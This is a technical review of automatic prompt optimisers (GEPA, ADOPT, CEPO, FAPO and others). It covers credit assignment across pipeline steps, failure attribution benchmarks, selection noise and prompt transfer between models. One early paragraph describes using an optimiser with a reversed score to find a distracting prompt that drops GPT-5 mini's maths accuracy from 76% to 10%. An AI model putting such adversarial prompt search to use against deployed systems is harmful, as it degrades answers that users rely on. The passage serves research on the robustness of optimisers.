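GEPA beat MIPROv2 without using separate worked examples, which MIPROv2 did use. In the 2024 tests, examples had mattered more than instructions. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change partly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and diagnosing errors from a trace. On HotpotQA, MIPROv2 gained 20 points with examples but nothing from its new instructions alone, while GEPA's instructions alone gained 31 points. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which makes every later call cheaper.

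The comparison was fairly even-handed. Several of MIPRO's developers, including Opsahl-Ong, also worked on GEPA, so they probably knew how to run MIPROv2 well. All the optimisers had about the same number of runs, and the GPT-4.1 mini experiments cost $86 for GEPA and $76 for MIPROv2. TextGrad was at a disadvantage because, unlike GEPA, it can't accept separate feedback for each step. Independent tests have found smaller leads for GEPA. In *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), an APE-style loop matched GEPA's average on GPT-4.1 mini with 55% fewer runs, although GEPA stayed six points ahead on HotpotQA.

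An optimiser improves whatever the score measures, so the choice of score matters as much as the choice of optimiser. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA looked for instructions that made GPT-5 mini fail. The resulting prompt kept the task and the required answer format but added trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins. Accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most of its answers, the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of giving a number.

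### Doing the same work by hand

An automatic optimiser follows much the same loop as a developer who reads failed runs, edits a prompt and tries again. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that a program runs but a person could also follow. The program runs the current prompt on training examples, collects the wrong answers, writes several revisions based on them, and picks the best using separate validation examples. After three rounds, it measures the final prompt once on a test set. The study used 100 to 300 examples, half for training and half for validation.

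A developer who read 20 failed runs of the second-search step might notice that many of the queries only repeat the user's question. They could then add the line "search for what the first summary leaves out", which would capture the main idea of GEPA's page-long prompt after about an hour of work. The later gains are harder to get by hand. With GPT-4.1 mini on HotpotQA, GEPA requested 69 rewrites, each based on three traces, which would take a person about 17 hours at 15 minutes per rewrite.

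People also often rerun only the question that failed, which shows whether the new line fixes that question but not whether it breaks others. They usually keep only the current version too, so they lose the lesson in a candidate like B when they replace it. A developer can avoid both problems with a spreadsheet that has a row for each validation question and a column for each version of the prompt. With 30 questions, though, the standard error is almost nine points, so only large improvements will be visible.

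An optimiser can also start from a prompt that a person has already written. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), one model reviews another's tool calls before they run. GEPA rewrote the reviewer's prompt, which grew from 358 tokens to 1,599. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on one kind of test and from 87.6% to 90.4% on another. These gains are much smaller than GEPA's on HotpotQA, where it started from nearly empty instructions, so a developer should expect less from an optimiser when the existing prompt is already good.

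A developer can do some things that these optimisers can't, such as asking the shop's manager what "active customer" means, noticing that the expected answer to a training question is wrong, or deciding that the pipeline needs a third search. GEPA, as Agrawal and colleagues tested it, would only rewrite the pipeline's four existing prompts.

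## How does an optimiser find the step that caused a failure?

A wrong answer shows that a pipeline failed, but not which of its prompts to change. GEPA avoids this problem by rewriting the steps in turn. Other optimisers try to identify the responsible step, which researchers call credit assignment.

The main difficulty is that a training example usually contains only a question and its expected answer, with no labels for the intermediate steps. For the Benedetti question, the data include the right division but no correct first summary or second query, and many different queries would have worked. HotpotQA is unusual in also listing the relevant articles.

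A wrong division scores 0 whichever of the four steps caused it. Later steps can also hide a mistake. If the second query finds nothing useful but the answering model produces the club's division from its training, the score is 1 and the bad query looks like a good one. A good query scores 0 when a later step fails to use its results.

### Replacing one output at a time

The most direct test is to replace one step's output with a correct one, keep the earlier steps unchanged, rerun the later ones, and check whether the final answer is correct. In the Benedetti pipeline, the results would normally look like this.

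| Actual fault | Correct first summary | Correct second query | Correct second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summary omits the club | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |
| Second query repeats the question | Still wrong | Repaired | Repaired |
| Second summary drops the division | Still wrong | Still wrong | Repaired |
| Final step ignores the summaries | Still wrong | Still wrong | Still wrong |

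Replacing a late step's output with a correct one fixes the answer after almost any earlier fault, so the step that caused the failure is the earliest one whose replacement fixes the answer. Testing the three replacements takes six model calls in total, compared with four for the original run.

Replacing one step's output at a time doesn't work if two steps are at fault, as when the query repeats the question and the final step ignores the summaries. The developer then has to try combinations. A replacement can also contain too much information, as when a "correct" query already names the division that the later steps were meant to find. Finally, model outputs are random, so a rerun may succeed by luck. If plain reruns succeed three times in ten and reruns with a corrected query succeed nine times in ten, the correction accounts for only six of the nine successes.

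Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about why an agent failed should rest on reruns like these, because reading a finished trace can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They cite ChainSWE, in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

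Reruns are harder for agents than for a fixed pipeline, because editing the record of an action, such as sending an email, doesn't undo it. Restoring a saved state can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated tool environment, and five copies of each state always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved states omitted the position in the random-number sequence that decided when a tool failed. The experiment used no language model and the final grades never changed, so the practical effect may be small. Still, a replacement test should include a rerun that changes nothing and compare it with the original.

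### ADOPT: guessing what each step should have produced

The replacement test needs correct outputs for the middle steps, and usually nobody has written any. *ADOPT* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a language model to write them. In each round, the optimiser runs the pipeline on 50 training examples and picks up to five successes and five failures. A model reads the pipeline's code, prompts and successful traces, and describes how each step's output affects the final answer. For each failure, a model explains how the final answer differs from the expected one. Another call uses that explanation and the description of a step's effect to work out how the step should have behaved, and a further call writes the output it should have produced.

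For a HotpotQA question about where the game Angry Birds first launched, the expected answer was New Zealand, but the pipeline answered with iOS and Maemo devices. Both of its search queries roughly repeated the question. The corrected query was "In which country was the Angry Birds game first released", although the training data contained no queries.

ADOPT collects these corrected outputs as training examples for one step, so any single-prompt optimiser can write new candidate prompts from them. It then searches for the combination of candidates with the best final score. The published procedure doesn't rerun the pipeline with the corrected query to check that the answer changes. A wrong guess about which step caused the failure therefore shows up only later, if the new prompt fails to raise the score.

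The number of candidates each step gets in the next round depends on its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For step i in a pipeline of m steps,

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is any set of the other steps, and v(S) is the score when the steps in S use their new prompts and the rest keep their old ones. Suppose a two-step pipeline scores 52% with its old prompts, 60% with only a new query prompt, 54% with only a new answer prompt, and 69% with both. The query prompt adds 8 points if it changes first and 15 if it changes second, an average of 11.5. The answer prompt adds 2 or 9, an average of 5.5. Together they account for the full 17-point gain, and the query step gets more candidates. ADOPT estimates these values from combinations it has already scored, so they need no extra runs.

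The table gives accuracy with Qwen2.5-72B, and the tokens each method used during optimisation.

| Method | HotpotQA | HoVer | Tokens, HotpotQA | Tokens, HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 52% | 55% | – | – |
| MIPRO | 62% | 62% | 11.8 million | 75.5 million |
| GEPA | 63% | 65% | 4.7 million | 31.1 million |
| ADOPT | 69% | 71% | 5.5 million | 43.3 million |
| ADOPT, no dependency analysis | 64% | 67% | – | – |
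| ADOPT, equal effort on all steps | 68% | 71% | 8.6 million | 62.3 million |

ADOPT also beat GEPA by two to six points on three other tasks. Without the analysis of how steps affect the answer, it fell to about GEPA's level. The Shapley values barely changed accuracy but cut token use by about a third. The largest loss, seven points on HotpotQA, came from removing the search over combinations. Because the search also rejects new prompts that are worse than the old ones, this loss doesn't show that the steps' prompts depend on each other, and other tests suggest they hardly do.

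The reported lead over GEPA may be overstated. Zhao and colleagues describe GEPA as learning only from feedback on the final output. If they ran it that way, it did not receive the lists of missing documents that it received in the GEPA paper's HotpotQA test.

### CEPO: separating team rules from individual work

*CEPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the prompts into two layers instead of trying to attribute each failure to one step. Every agent receives the same coordinator prompt, with rules for the whole team, followed by its own executor prompt. In the Benedetti pipeline, "copy names exactly" would belong in the coordinator prompt, and "search for what the first summary leaves out" in the second-search step's executor prompt.

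CEPO works with an existing optimiser. It first improves the shared prompt while keeping the agents' individual prompts unchanged, then improves the prompts of selected agents while keeping the shared prompt unchanged. Both phases use failed runs as feedback and choose prompts by the whole team's score on validation examples. CEPO instructs the rewriting model to look for teamwork problems in the first phase and for faults in a single agent's work in the second.

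The most detailed test used a five-agent system that answers questions about long documents. It scored 54.1 with its original prompts. PE2, an existing prompt optimiser, raised this to 57.9 with 5,714 model calls inside the system, but reached only 57.4 with 11,945 calls. With CEPO added, PE2 reached 60.1 with 3,120 calls and 61.0 with 11,458. When the researchers swapped the two sets of rewriting instructions, the score dropped to 57.7, so the extra prompt layer alone doesn't explain the gain.

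CEPO improved all three single-prompt optimisers on all five document tests, by 0.6 to 6.5 points. It added only about one point on average to MASPO, which was already designed for teams of agents. The developer still chooses which agents to improve in the second phase, so part of the credit assignment remains manual.

### Blame across rounds, and blame from gradients

In a debate, the same agents speak several times, so an optimiser has to find the round that went wrong as well as the agent. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (Li, Song and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that adds a step to each round to merge the agents' answers. A language model grades each agent, and the two worst get new prompts. The credit of a merging step changes only when its result is wrong although at least one agent had the right answer. This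 makes sense because the mistake must then lie in the merging. If a round's credit falls low enough, the optimiser rewrites that round's merging prompt.

The method starts from prompts that MIPROv2 has already improved, so using it requires running both optimisers. It used 100 examples per dataset and beat MIPROv2 in 18 of 24 combinations of model, debate system and question set, but its average lead across all 24 was only 1.1 points. In four combinations it did worse than the original prompts.

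*GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, June 2026) uses real gradients where TextGrad uses written criticism. It calculates how strongly a small change in one agent's output would affect the probability of a later agent's output. For each output, it keeps the earlier output that influenced it most, which produces a chain from the final error back to the start. GPT-4 reads these chains and rewrites the prompts.

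This takes few runs (30 training conversations in a travel-booking test), but each one needs heavy computation inside a model whose weights are available. With Qwen3 32B, the agent team's accuracy at tracking everything the user wanted rose from 28.9% to 54.4%, above a single agent's 44.4%. With Llama 3.3 70B, one variant cut the share of successful conversations from 57% to 7%. The comparisons were with unoptimised teams and single agents, so they don't show whether gradients work better than another optimiser. The step with the most influence on the answer may also not be at fault, since it could be a correct summary.

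### How often does a model blame the right step?

Most of these methods rely on a language model to interpret a trace. Researchers test how well models do this on failed runs labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Who&When contains natural failures, while *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 artificial ones, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error.

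*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, October 2026) compared eight methods on 1,228 of these runs, all using the same model, Jev. The simplest method gives the model the whole trace and asks for the agent and step. BLADE first estimates which earlier messages each step relied on, then checks whether the step used them faithfully. In one failed run, a program correctly found that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

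| Failed runs | Agent, whole trace | Step, whole trace | Agent, BLADE | Step, BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, hand-built system | 50.0 | 24.1 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| Natural, automatically built systems | 64.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| Injected, Magentic-One | 80.4 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 80.9 |
| Injected, DyLAN | 59.9 | 52.6 | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| Injected, MetaGPT | 46.9 | 54.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

The hand-built system is also based on Magentic-One, but BLADE found the decisive step in 31% of its natural failures, compared with 81% of the injected ones. An injected error occurs in a run that had gone well until then, while a natural failure may contain several mistakes, any of which could have caused it. The natural figures are probably the better guide to real use, although the hand-built set has only 58 runs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that removes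 irrelevant parts of the trace before the model reads it. Across all the natural failures, this method identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the decisive step in 50.0%.

Even these scores may overstate how well the models find the failing step. In 636 of the 811 injected Magentic-One runs, a leftover log entry revealed the injected step until Guo and colleagues removed it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a predictor that never compares steps could match or beat GPT-4.1 on every benchmark it examined. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends taking three simple rules, which always guess the first, middle or last step, and subtracting the best rule's score from a model's score.

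An optimiser mainly needs to identify the agent at fault, because that determines which prompt to rewrite. If one of four prompts is at fault and the first rewrite of it works, trying the prompts in turn takes 2.5 rewrites on average. If a model identifies the faulty prompt 60% of the time, and the optimiser tries the other three in turn after a miss, the average falls to 1.8. In GEPA's HotpotQA setup, a rejected rewrite uses six runs, so using the model saves about four runs on average.

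With 20 steps, the averages are 10.5 and 5.0, and the saving grows to 33 runs. But longer traces are harder to read. BLADE found the injected step in 78.8% of Magentic-One runs with four to seven agent steps, and in 56.1% of longer ones. A model that misreads one trace may misread similar ones in the same way, so an optimiser that relies only on its diagnoses might never rewrite the faulty prompt, whereas GEPA's rotation eventually reaches every prompt.

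## Do the gains hold up on new questions and new models?

The people who built the optimisers reported most of the gains described so far. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on four tasks. In 49% of the runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, the final prompt had a lower test score than the unoptimised one. The paper also tested whether the prompts in a pipeline depend on each other, which optimisers that search over combinations of prompts assume.

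### Do the prompts of two steps interact?

For this test, Zhang and colleagues used pipelines with two steps. They took ten prompts for each step and ran all 100 pairs, for a total of 18,000 runs. Some questions are easier than others, so they first subtracted each question's average score. They then split the score of each pair into parts:

score of pair (i, j) = average + effect of first prompt i + effect of second prompt j + interaction of i and j

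In the two-step example used earlier for Shapley values, the interaction is the 7 points that the two new prompts gained together beyond the sum of their separate gains. To test for interactions, Zhang and colleagues used the F statistic, which divides the variation from interactions by the variation from noise and is near 1 when the prompts don't interact. Every F was below 1.0, and no p-value was under 0.52. Picking the best prompt for each step separately scored within 3.3 points of the best pair. If this holds in general, developers can tune one step at a time and avoid the larger search over combinations.

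A non-significant result doesn't prove that the prompts are independent, though, because the test averages over all 9 × 9 = 81 interaction terms in a 10 by 10 grid. Suppose one pair scores 20 points higher than the separate effects of its two prompts would predict, because the first prompt produces the format that the second one is written for. With 30 questions per pair and noise of 30 points per answer, the expected F is only about 1.13, and the test would usually miss the effect.

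The prompts in the grid also differed mainly in strategy, tone and structure, and such changes are unlikely to interact. But the prompt that GEPA wrote for the second search in the Benedetti pipeline describes what another step has already done, and changing the format of the first summary could break the step that reads it. The experiment therefore shows that general changes of style can be tuned separately, at least in two-step pipelines.

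### Seventy-two runs on Claude Haiku

The study of optimisers used single prompts rather than pipelines, although its subtitle refers to compound AI systems. Zhang and colleagues tested APE, OPRO, two evolutionary methods (EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder), a DSPy-style method, and their own method, PROSE. Each optimiser had 20 training questions and ran three times on each task, which makes 72 runs per model.

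With Haiku, all six optimisers beat the original prompt on one task, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. The 49% of runs that scored below the original prompt is a share of the runs on all four tasks, including this one. If all 18 runs on this task beat the original, then 35 of the 54 runs on the other three tasks, or 65%, scored below it.

On Amazon's Nova Lite, a small and cheap model, no task produced a gain for all six. The table gives the test scores.

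| Task | Original prompt | Best optimiser | Worst optimiser | Optimisers below the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench | 80.4 | 81.9 | 80.2 | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 69.1 | 5 of 6 |
| WildBench | 64.6 | 65.6 | 60.2 | 4 of 6 |
| XSum | 73.5 | 73.9 | 71.8 | 4 of 6 |

In 22 of the 24 combinations of optimiser and task, the score moved by less than two points, and the average change was a loss of about a third of a point. If an optimised prompt is about as good as the original, chance decides which one scores higher, and each will win about half the time. The coin-flip result therefore doesn't mean that optimisation does serious damage in half the runs.

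Zhang and colleagues designed PROSE to prevent harmful changes. It ranks prompts partly by how steady their scores are and how badly they do in the worst cases. But the researchers report that it was no more robust than the simpler methods.

### The headroom test

Zhang and colleagues attribute the one success to what they call a "can but doesn't" pattern. The task rewarded an output format that Haiku could produce but didn't use by default, so a prompt that asked for the format raised the score. Before any optimisation, they recommend running a small version of the grid experiment, for about $80, to see whether the steps interact. They also recommend a ten-minute headroom test to look for a specific format or structure that the model can produce but doesn't use unprompted.

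A developer can look for headroom by reading some low-scoring outputs and checking whether they share a formatting mistake. In the Benedetti pipeline, for example, the final step might answer in a full sentence when the marking program expects only the name of the division. The developer adds one line asking for a short answer and reruns the same questions. If the score jumps, the prompt had headroom, and an optimiser may find more. If nothing the developer tries changes the score, an optimiser probably won't help much.

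The check takes little enough effort to be worth doing, but the evidence for it is thin. Zhang and colleagues found the pattern after seeing the results, and it rests on one successful task out of four on one model. The pattern also seems too narrow. Much of GEPA's gain on HotpotQA probably came from telling the second search to look for what the first had missed, which concerns the query's content rather than its format. On the heart disease task, worked examples nearly tripled Llama's score. "Can but doesn't" fits both cases only if it covers behaviour as well as format.

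### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

With only 20 training questions, a prompt can score well largely by luck. Suppose an optimiser writes 100 prompts that are all as good as the original. Their scores will still differ because each is measured on a limited sample of questions, and the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above their true accuracy. If that accuracy is 60%, the highest score will be too high by about 7 percentage points with 300 questions and about 22 with 30. This is selection noise, and the resulting overestimate is also called the winner's curse. These figures assume independent scores. In practice, the prompts are tested on the same questions and tend to get the same ones right, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

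Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates that really do differ. Let s be the spread of their true scores and e the random error in each measured score. The winner's lead over the average candidate is then overstated by

(1 − h²) · √(s² + e²) · κ, where h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Here h² is the share of the measured differences that is real, and κ is the expected lead of the best of K random draws. κ is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. With a true spread of 2 points, an error of 6 points and 16 candidates, the winner appears to lead by 11.2 points, but only 1.1 of those are real. Using more questions reduces e, and trying more candidates raises κ.

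Hu and Tang measured the effect in GEPA, using Qwen3.5-4B to do the tasks and a larger Qwen model to write the prompts. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types, and in Banking77, it sorts messages from bank customers by intent. GEPA chose its prompt using 16 validation questions. Hu and Tang then scored the original and final prompts on 600 questions that GEPA had not used. The table gives the gains in points.

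| Task and starting point | Gain on GEPA's 16 questions | Gain on 600 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, basic prompt | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, basic prompt | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, basic prompt | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC, already optimised prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, already optimised prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 |

With 256 validation questions, the two figures differed by at most about three points. But the larger set didn't improve GEPA's final prompts, because each full validation pass used more of the budget. After 1,000 runs, GEPA had found only three candidates. MIPROv2, which writes its instructions in advance, did benefit from the larger set. On TREC, it gained 11.4 points on new questions when it chose with 256 validation questions and 5.8 with 16.

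The same study included simple loops in which a model rewrote its own instruction and kept any version that scored higher. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the current version, so most of the later gains that the loop accepted on a small set could have been luck. Stricter acceptance rules didn't help over whole runs. On TREC, a rule that accepted only statistically significant gains ended 7 and 12 points behind keeping the higher-scoring version, because it also rejected real improvements.

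Generating many candidates is still useful, even though it makes the optimiser's own score unreliable. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested whether validation helps by blocking bad rewrites or by giving the optimiser more chances to find a good one. On a reasoning task called Web of Lies, choosing the best of five rewrites clearly beat accepting each rewrite without a check, but validating a single rewrite did not. The benefit in that test therefore came mainly from having more tries.

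The remedy is to score the original and final prompts on questions the optimiser has never used. Hu and Tang found that 64 such questions, or 128 runs, removed the average bias in the loops' reported gains and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of two or three points, which takes a few hundred questions.

A developer can also compare a gain with what luck alone would produce. If σ is the standard deviation, across n questions, of the difference between the new and old prompts' scores, a rough scale for the luckiest of k candidates is

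σ · √(2 ln k / n)

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a GEPA run on HotpotQA with n = 100, k = 9 and σ = 0.181. For these values, the formula gives an expected gain of 3.8 points from chance alone, while GEPA's gain on the validation questions was 1.3 points. The formula overstates the effect for small k, but in a simulation where no prompt was really better, the best of nine still typically gained 2.6 points.

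### What happens with more data

Agrawal and colleagues, who developed GEPA, can reply that Zhang and colleagues tested older or simpler optimisers with too few questions. Agrawal's team gave GEPA 450 questions to work with on HotpotQA, and they report gains in test scores on their six tasks, so selection noise on the validation set doesn't inflate the gains.

Chen independently reran the same six tasks and got similar average test gains for GEPA, 11.4 points on Qwen3 8B and 10.9 on GPT-4.1 mini. GEPA beat the original prompt in all 12 combinations of task and model. The gains ranged from 1.7 points on IFBench to 28.9 on HotpotQA, both with GPT-4.1 mini.

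Chen's results also show that a small validation set can mislead a prompt search. In his version of APE, the chosen IFBench prompt scored 96.7% on the validation questions and 51.5% on the test. Some of that 45-point gap may come from harder test questions, which is difficult to check because Chen doesn't give the original prompt's validation score. His AIME-2025 results with Qwen3 8B allow a cleaner comparison. When Chen validated on the first 15 of 45 questions, the chosen prompt scored 73.3% on validation and 46.0% on the test. When he drew the 15 questions at random, it scored 66.7% and 55.3%.

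Running the search for longer can lower test scores. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the number of runs raised the validation score but lowered the test score. On HotpotQA, six times as many runs raised GPT-4.1 mini's test score from 59.0% to 63.7% but slightly lowered Qwen3's.

Long prompts can also contain details that don't carry over to new cases. In Chen's test on PUPA, GEPA's instruction for removing private details was 6,074 characters long and included exceptions taken from individual training cases. It scored 90.1%, while a 742-character instruction with one general rule scored 94.1%. On HotpotQA, however, GEPA's longer prompts did better than Chen's short ones.

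Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) also defend optimisers in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, arguing that many failures come from choices the developer makes before the search starts. One of them, Ching-An Cheng, helped build an optimiser called Trace. In one test, an optimiser improved code that trains a prediction model. On a task about spaceship passengers, its best result beat 86.6% of human entries when it started from several small functions and 72.7% when it started from one large function. On a house price task, starting from one large function worked better, beating 75.6% of entries compared with 54.6% for the small functions.

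They also varied how many examples the optimiser saw before each change to a prompt and its answer-extraction code. Larger batches often helped at first, but the gains then levelled off, and the best size differed between tasks. This is a fair explanation of why some runs fail, but it doesn't help developers much, because nobody knows the right settings before trying several and measuring them on new questions. Keeping the best of those settings is also another round of selection.

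### Moving a prompt to another model

A gain that holds up on new questions may still disappear when the model changes. The clearest test is *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026), which collected prompts from seven optimisers, including APE, GEPA and EvoPrompt, for three classification tasks. It measured each prompt by its accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as one language in a set of six, because developers often want a classifier that works for everyone.

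To see how much of a gain luck could explain, one study resampled the test questions 4,000 times. Each time, it subtracted every prompt's observed gain, to simulate no prompt being better than the original, and recorded the largest gain that remained. On a task about toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the roughly 2.7 expected from luck alone. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points against 1.4 from luck, so that gain was probably real.

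Four gains on a worst group passed the statistical checks, all on Gemma 3 12B, the model the optimisers had used. Marchenko and Somov ran the four prompts unchanged on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. With the original prompt, both models were about as accurate as Gemma. None of the gains held on either model. On GPT-4o mini, all four turned into losses, and both MultiNLI losses were statistically significant. On Qwen3-235B, one MultiNLI prompt did significantly worse than the original.

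A gain that came from luck in the first measurement could disappear on a new model, but luck wouldn't usually produce a significant loss. The prompts probably corrected mistakes particular to Gemma, which hurt models that made different ones. Four prompts on two tasks are a small sample, and all four were chosen for one weak group, so gains in overall accuracy may transfer better.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Haiku and Nova Lite. Which tasks benefited and which methods worked depended on the model, so they advise developers to repeat the checks after every model update and to budget for optimisation as a recurring cost. An update can also change how a model handles requirements that the prompt leaves out, as the GPT-4o and Llama comparisons showed, even if the prompt stays the same.

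### How many deployed agents use an optimiser?

Few deployed agents used prompt optimisers in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of 53 deployed systems whose builders answered a question on prompts, 34% had prompts written entirely by hand, 45% had prompts people drafted with help from a language model, and 9%, about five systems, used a prompt optimiser. Only one of the 20 interviewed teams had explored automatic optimisation.

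Nie and colleagues also give a figure of 9%, but they took it from this survey, so it is not separate evidence. They describe the 9% as including "simple LLM-assisted prompt tuning", but in the survey, drafting with a model's help falls under the 45%.

The interviewed teams said they preferred methods they could control, understand and change quickly. In the survey, 15 of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers, which may be another obstacle. These 15 relied on user feedback, expert review or comparisons between live versions. An optimiser can't run without examples and a score, so they would have to build a test set first, which is slow in some fields. One team that automates insurance approvals learns whether an answer was right only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

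The sample is small and not random. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through Berkeley events and their own networks, and the team includes Agrawal, GEPA's first author, and Matei Zaharia, who worked on both GEPA and DSPy. The sample might well overrepresent users of optimisers. The survey ended in October 2025, three months after GEPA came out, so the share of teams using optimisers may have grown since.

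Some of the interviewed teams also had trouble with model updates, because their prompts, tests and surrounding code had become fitted to one model's behaviour and a newer model could break them. One team kept running an old model alongside the new one for this reason.

### Cutting prompts written for older models

AI companies now give different advice for different models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to nine separate guides for its current models, and the guide for Claude Fable 5.2 includes advice on prompts and harnesses designed for earlier models. If a technique's description names a particular model, Anthropic tells developers to "re-check it against your own evals [test sets] before applying it to another". OpenAI has also published guides for individual models, including GPT-5.2. Anthropic still recommends clear and specific instructions, and suggests showing a prompt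 to a colleague who knows little about the task to see whether they could follow it.

Newer models may need fewer instructions, though. When Anthropic moved its coding agent, Claude Code, to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the main instructions shrank only slightly, from 188 lines to 169, according to an outside developer's comparison, *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). The developer suspected that the new model had made some quick fixes unnecessary. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports a much larger cut, with over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions removed for the company's more advanced models. According to the technology site i-SCOOP, Anthropic saw no measurable loss on its coding tests. This is a single report from the company that makes both the agent and the model, and it doesn't show how the old and new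 prompts would compare in other people's projects.

*Prompts are the new legacy code* describes how the hosting company Upsun tried the same thing on a code review agent. Upsun removed about 80% of the prompt and all four subagents, each of which had read the same files to look for a different kind of fault. Both versions ran on Claude Opus 5. Upsun reports unchanged quality, reviews that were about 25% faster, and a fall in the cost of running its whole test set from roughly $20 to $7. Because Upsun cut the prompt and the subagents together, the test doesn't show which cut saved the money. Removing the subagents probably accounts for much of the savings, since the same files no longer had to be read four times.

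The test set had 25 cases, all written by hand. Even if none got worse, that is too few to rule out that the short prompt harms about one review in ten. Upsun also removed five cases that the short prompt had failed, on the grounds that they were false alarms and that the old prompt had passed them only because it contained a phrase that matched them. The old prompt was overfitted, as optimised prompts can be, but here the cause was people adding a small fix whenever a test failed. Dropping cases that a new prompt fails favours that prompt, however good the reason, so a fresh set of cases would have given a fairer comparison.

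Old instructions can also do unnoticed harm. Upsun's agent for diagnosing slow websites once found a real problem but left it out of its report. A narrow rule that a developer had added months earlier for an unrelated case made it ignore such findings. Upsun also found that listing the available data sources in the prompt worked better than prescribing the order of checks.

Maruoka (2026) describes how one such prompt grew in *小実験で試す、1〜2年前に作りこんだプロンプト最適化*, a Japanese developer's blog post. He asked a local Qwen model to write code for an image of a park with a swing and a bench. The swing's two ropes met at a single point, so he added instructions about where each rope should hang, how the seat should connect and how the shadows should fall. The prompt grew from 244 characters to 3,665 before three fresh drawings in a row passed his checks. Most of the added text explained how to draw a swing,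 and a stronger model may not need it.

Maruoka uses Anthropic's distinction between two kinds of instruction. Some make up for a model's weakness, like the lines about the ropes, and may become unnecessary as models improve. Others describe what a particular team wants, such as what the shop's manager means by an "active customer", which even a better model can't reliably guess. Before cutting an instruction, a developer can ask which kind it is, then check the cut on new cases. Maruoka accepted a shorter prompt for GPT-6.2 Sol only if three new drawings all passed and their average score was at least as high as with the long prompt.

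## When is the fault in the pipeline and not in the prompt?

Some failures come from the code around the model, so rewording the prompt cannot fix them. For example, the Benedetti pipeline hard-codes two searches, so no instruction to the query-writing step could add a third if a question needed one.

### Faults that wording can't repair

The simplest pipeline fault is too few searches. Claims in HoVer, the fact-checking test, often depend on several Wikipedia articles. Suppose a claim rests on a chain of four articles, each of which contains the name to search for next. A pipeline with three searches will usually stop one article short. In the earlier example, the search found the evidence for 60% of questions and accuracy was 61%. If the answering step never misused its evidence, accuracy would rise only to 70%. An extra search that raised the share of questions with evidence to 80% would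 bring accuracy to 73% with the old answering prompt.

A pipeline may also lack a check on a hard constraint, such as the IFBench rule that an answer must mention a word at least three times. A model may follow this rule 85% of the time, and better wording might raise that a little. A few lines of code can count the word and send the answer back if it appears fewer than three times. If attempts were independent, one retry would raise the success rate to about 98%. Real retries help less, because a model that gets a rule wrong once tends to get it wrong again.

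A harness is everything around the model in an agent system: code, tools, limits, memory and prompts. Many harnesses also shorten long tool results to save tokens, and the agent may not know that anything is missing. In *HARBOR* (2026), a component that compressed tool results saved the summary in place of the full output, so every later lookup used the shortened version. A prompt telling the agent to read the results carefully wouldn't have restored the missing text.

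### How FAPO decides to change the pipeline

*FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, June 2026) tested an optimiser that can repair faults like these. The name stands for Fully Automated Prompt Optimization, although the optimiser also edits code. The coding agent Claude Code runs the search, and the pipeline itself can use any model.

Claude Code first reads a file of rules for the task and writes down what it may change: the prompts, settings such as the number of passages to retrieve, or the structure of the pipeline. It then repeats these steps:

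1. It runs the pipeline on the training questions and saves every step's output.
2. A second agent sorts the failures by step and cause, starting with simple rules. For a search step, one rule measures how many of the question's words appear in the results. For the final step, another checks whether the right answer is there with extra text around it. The agent then marks each group of failures as fixable by a prompt or as structural.
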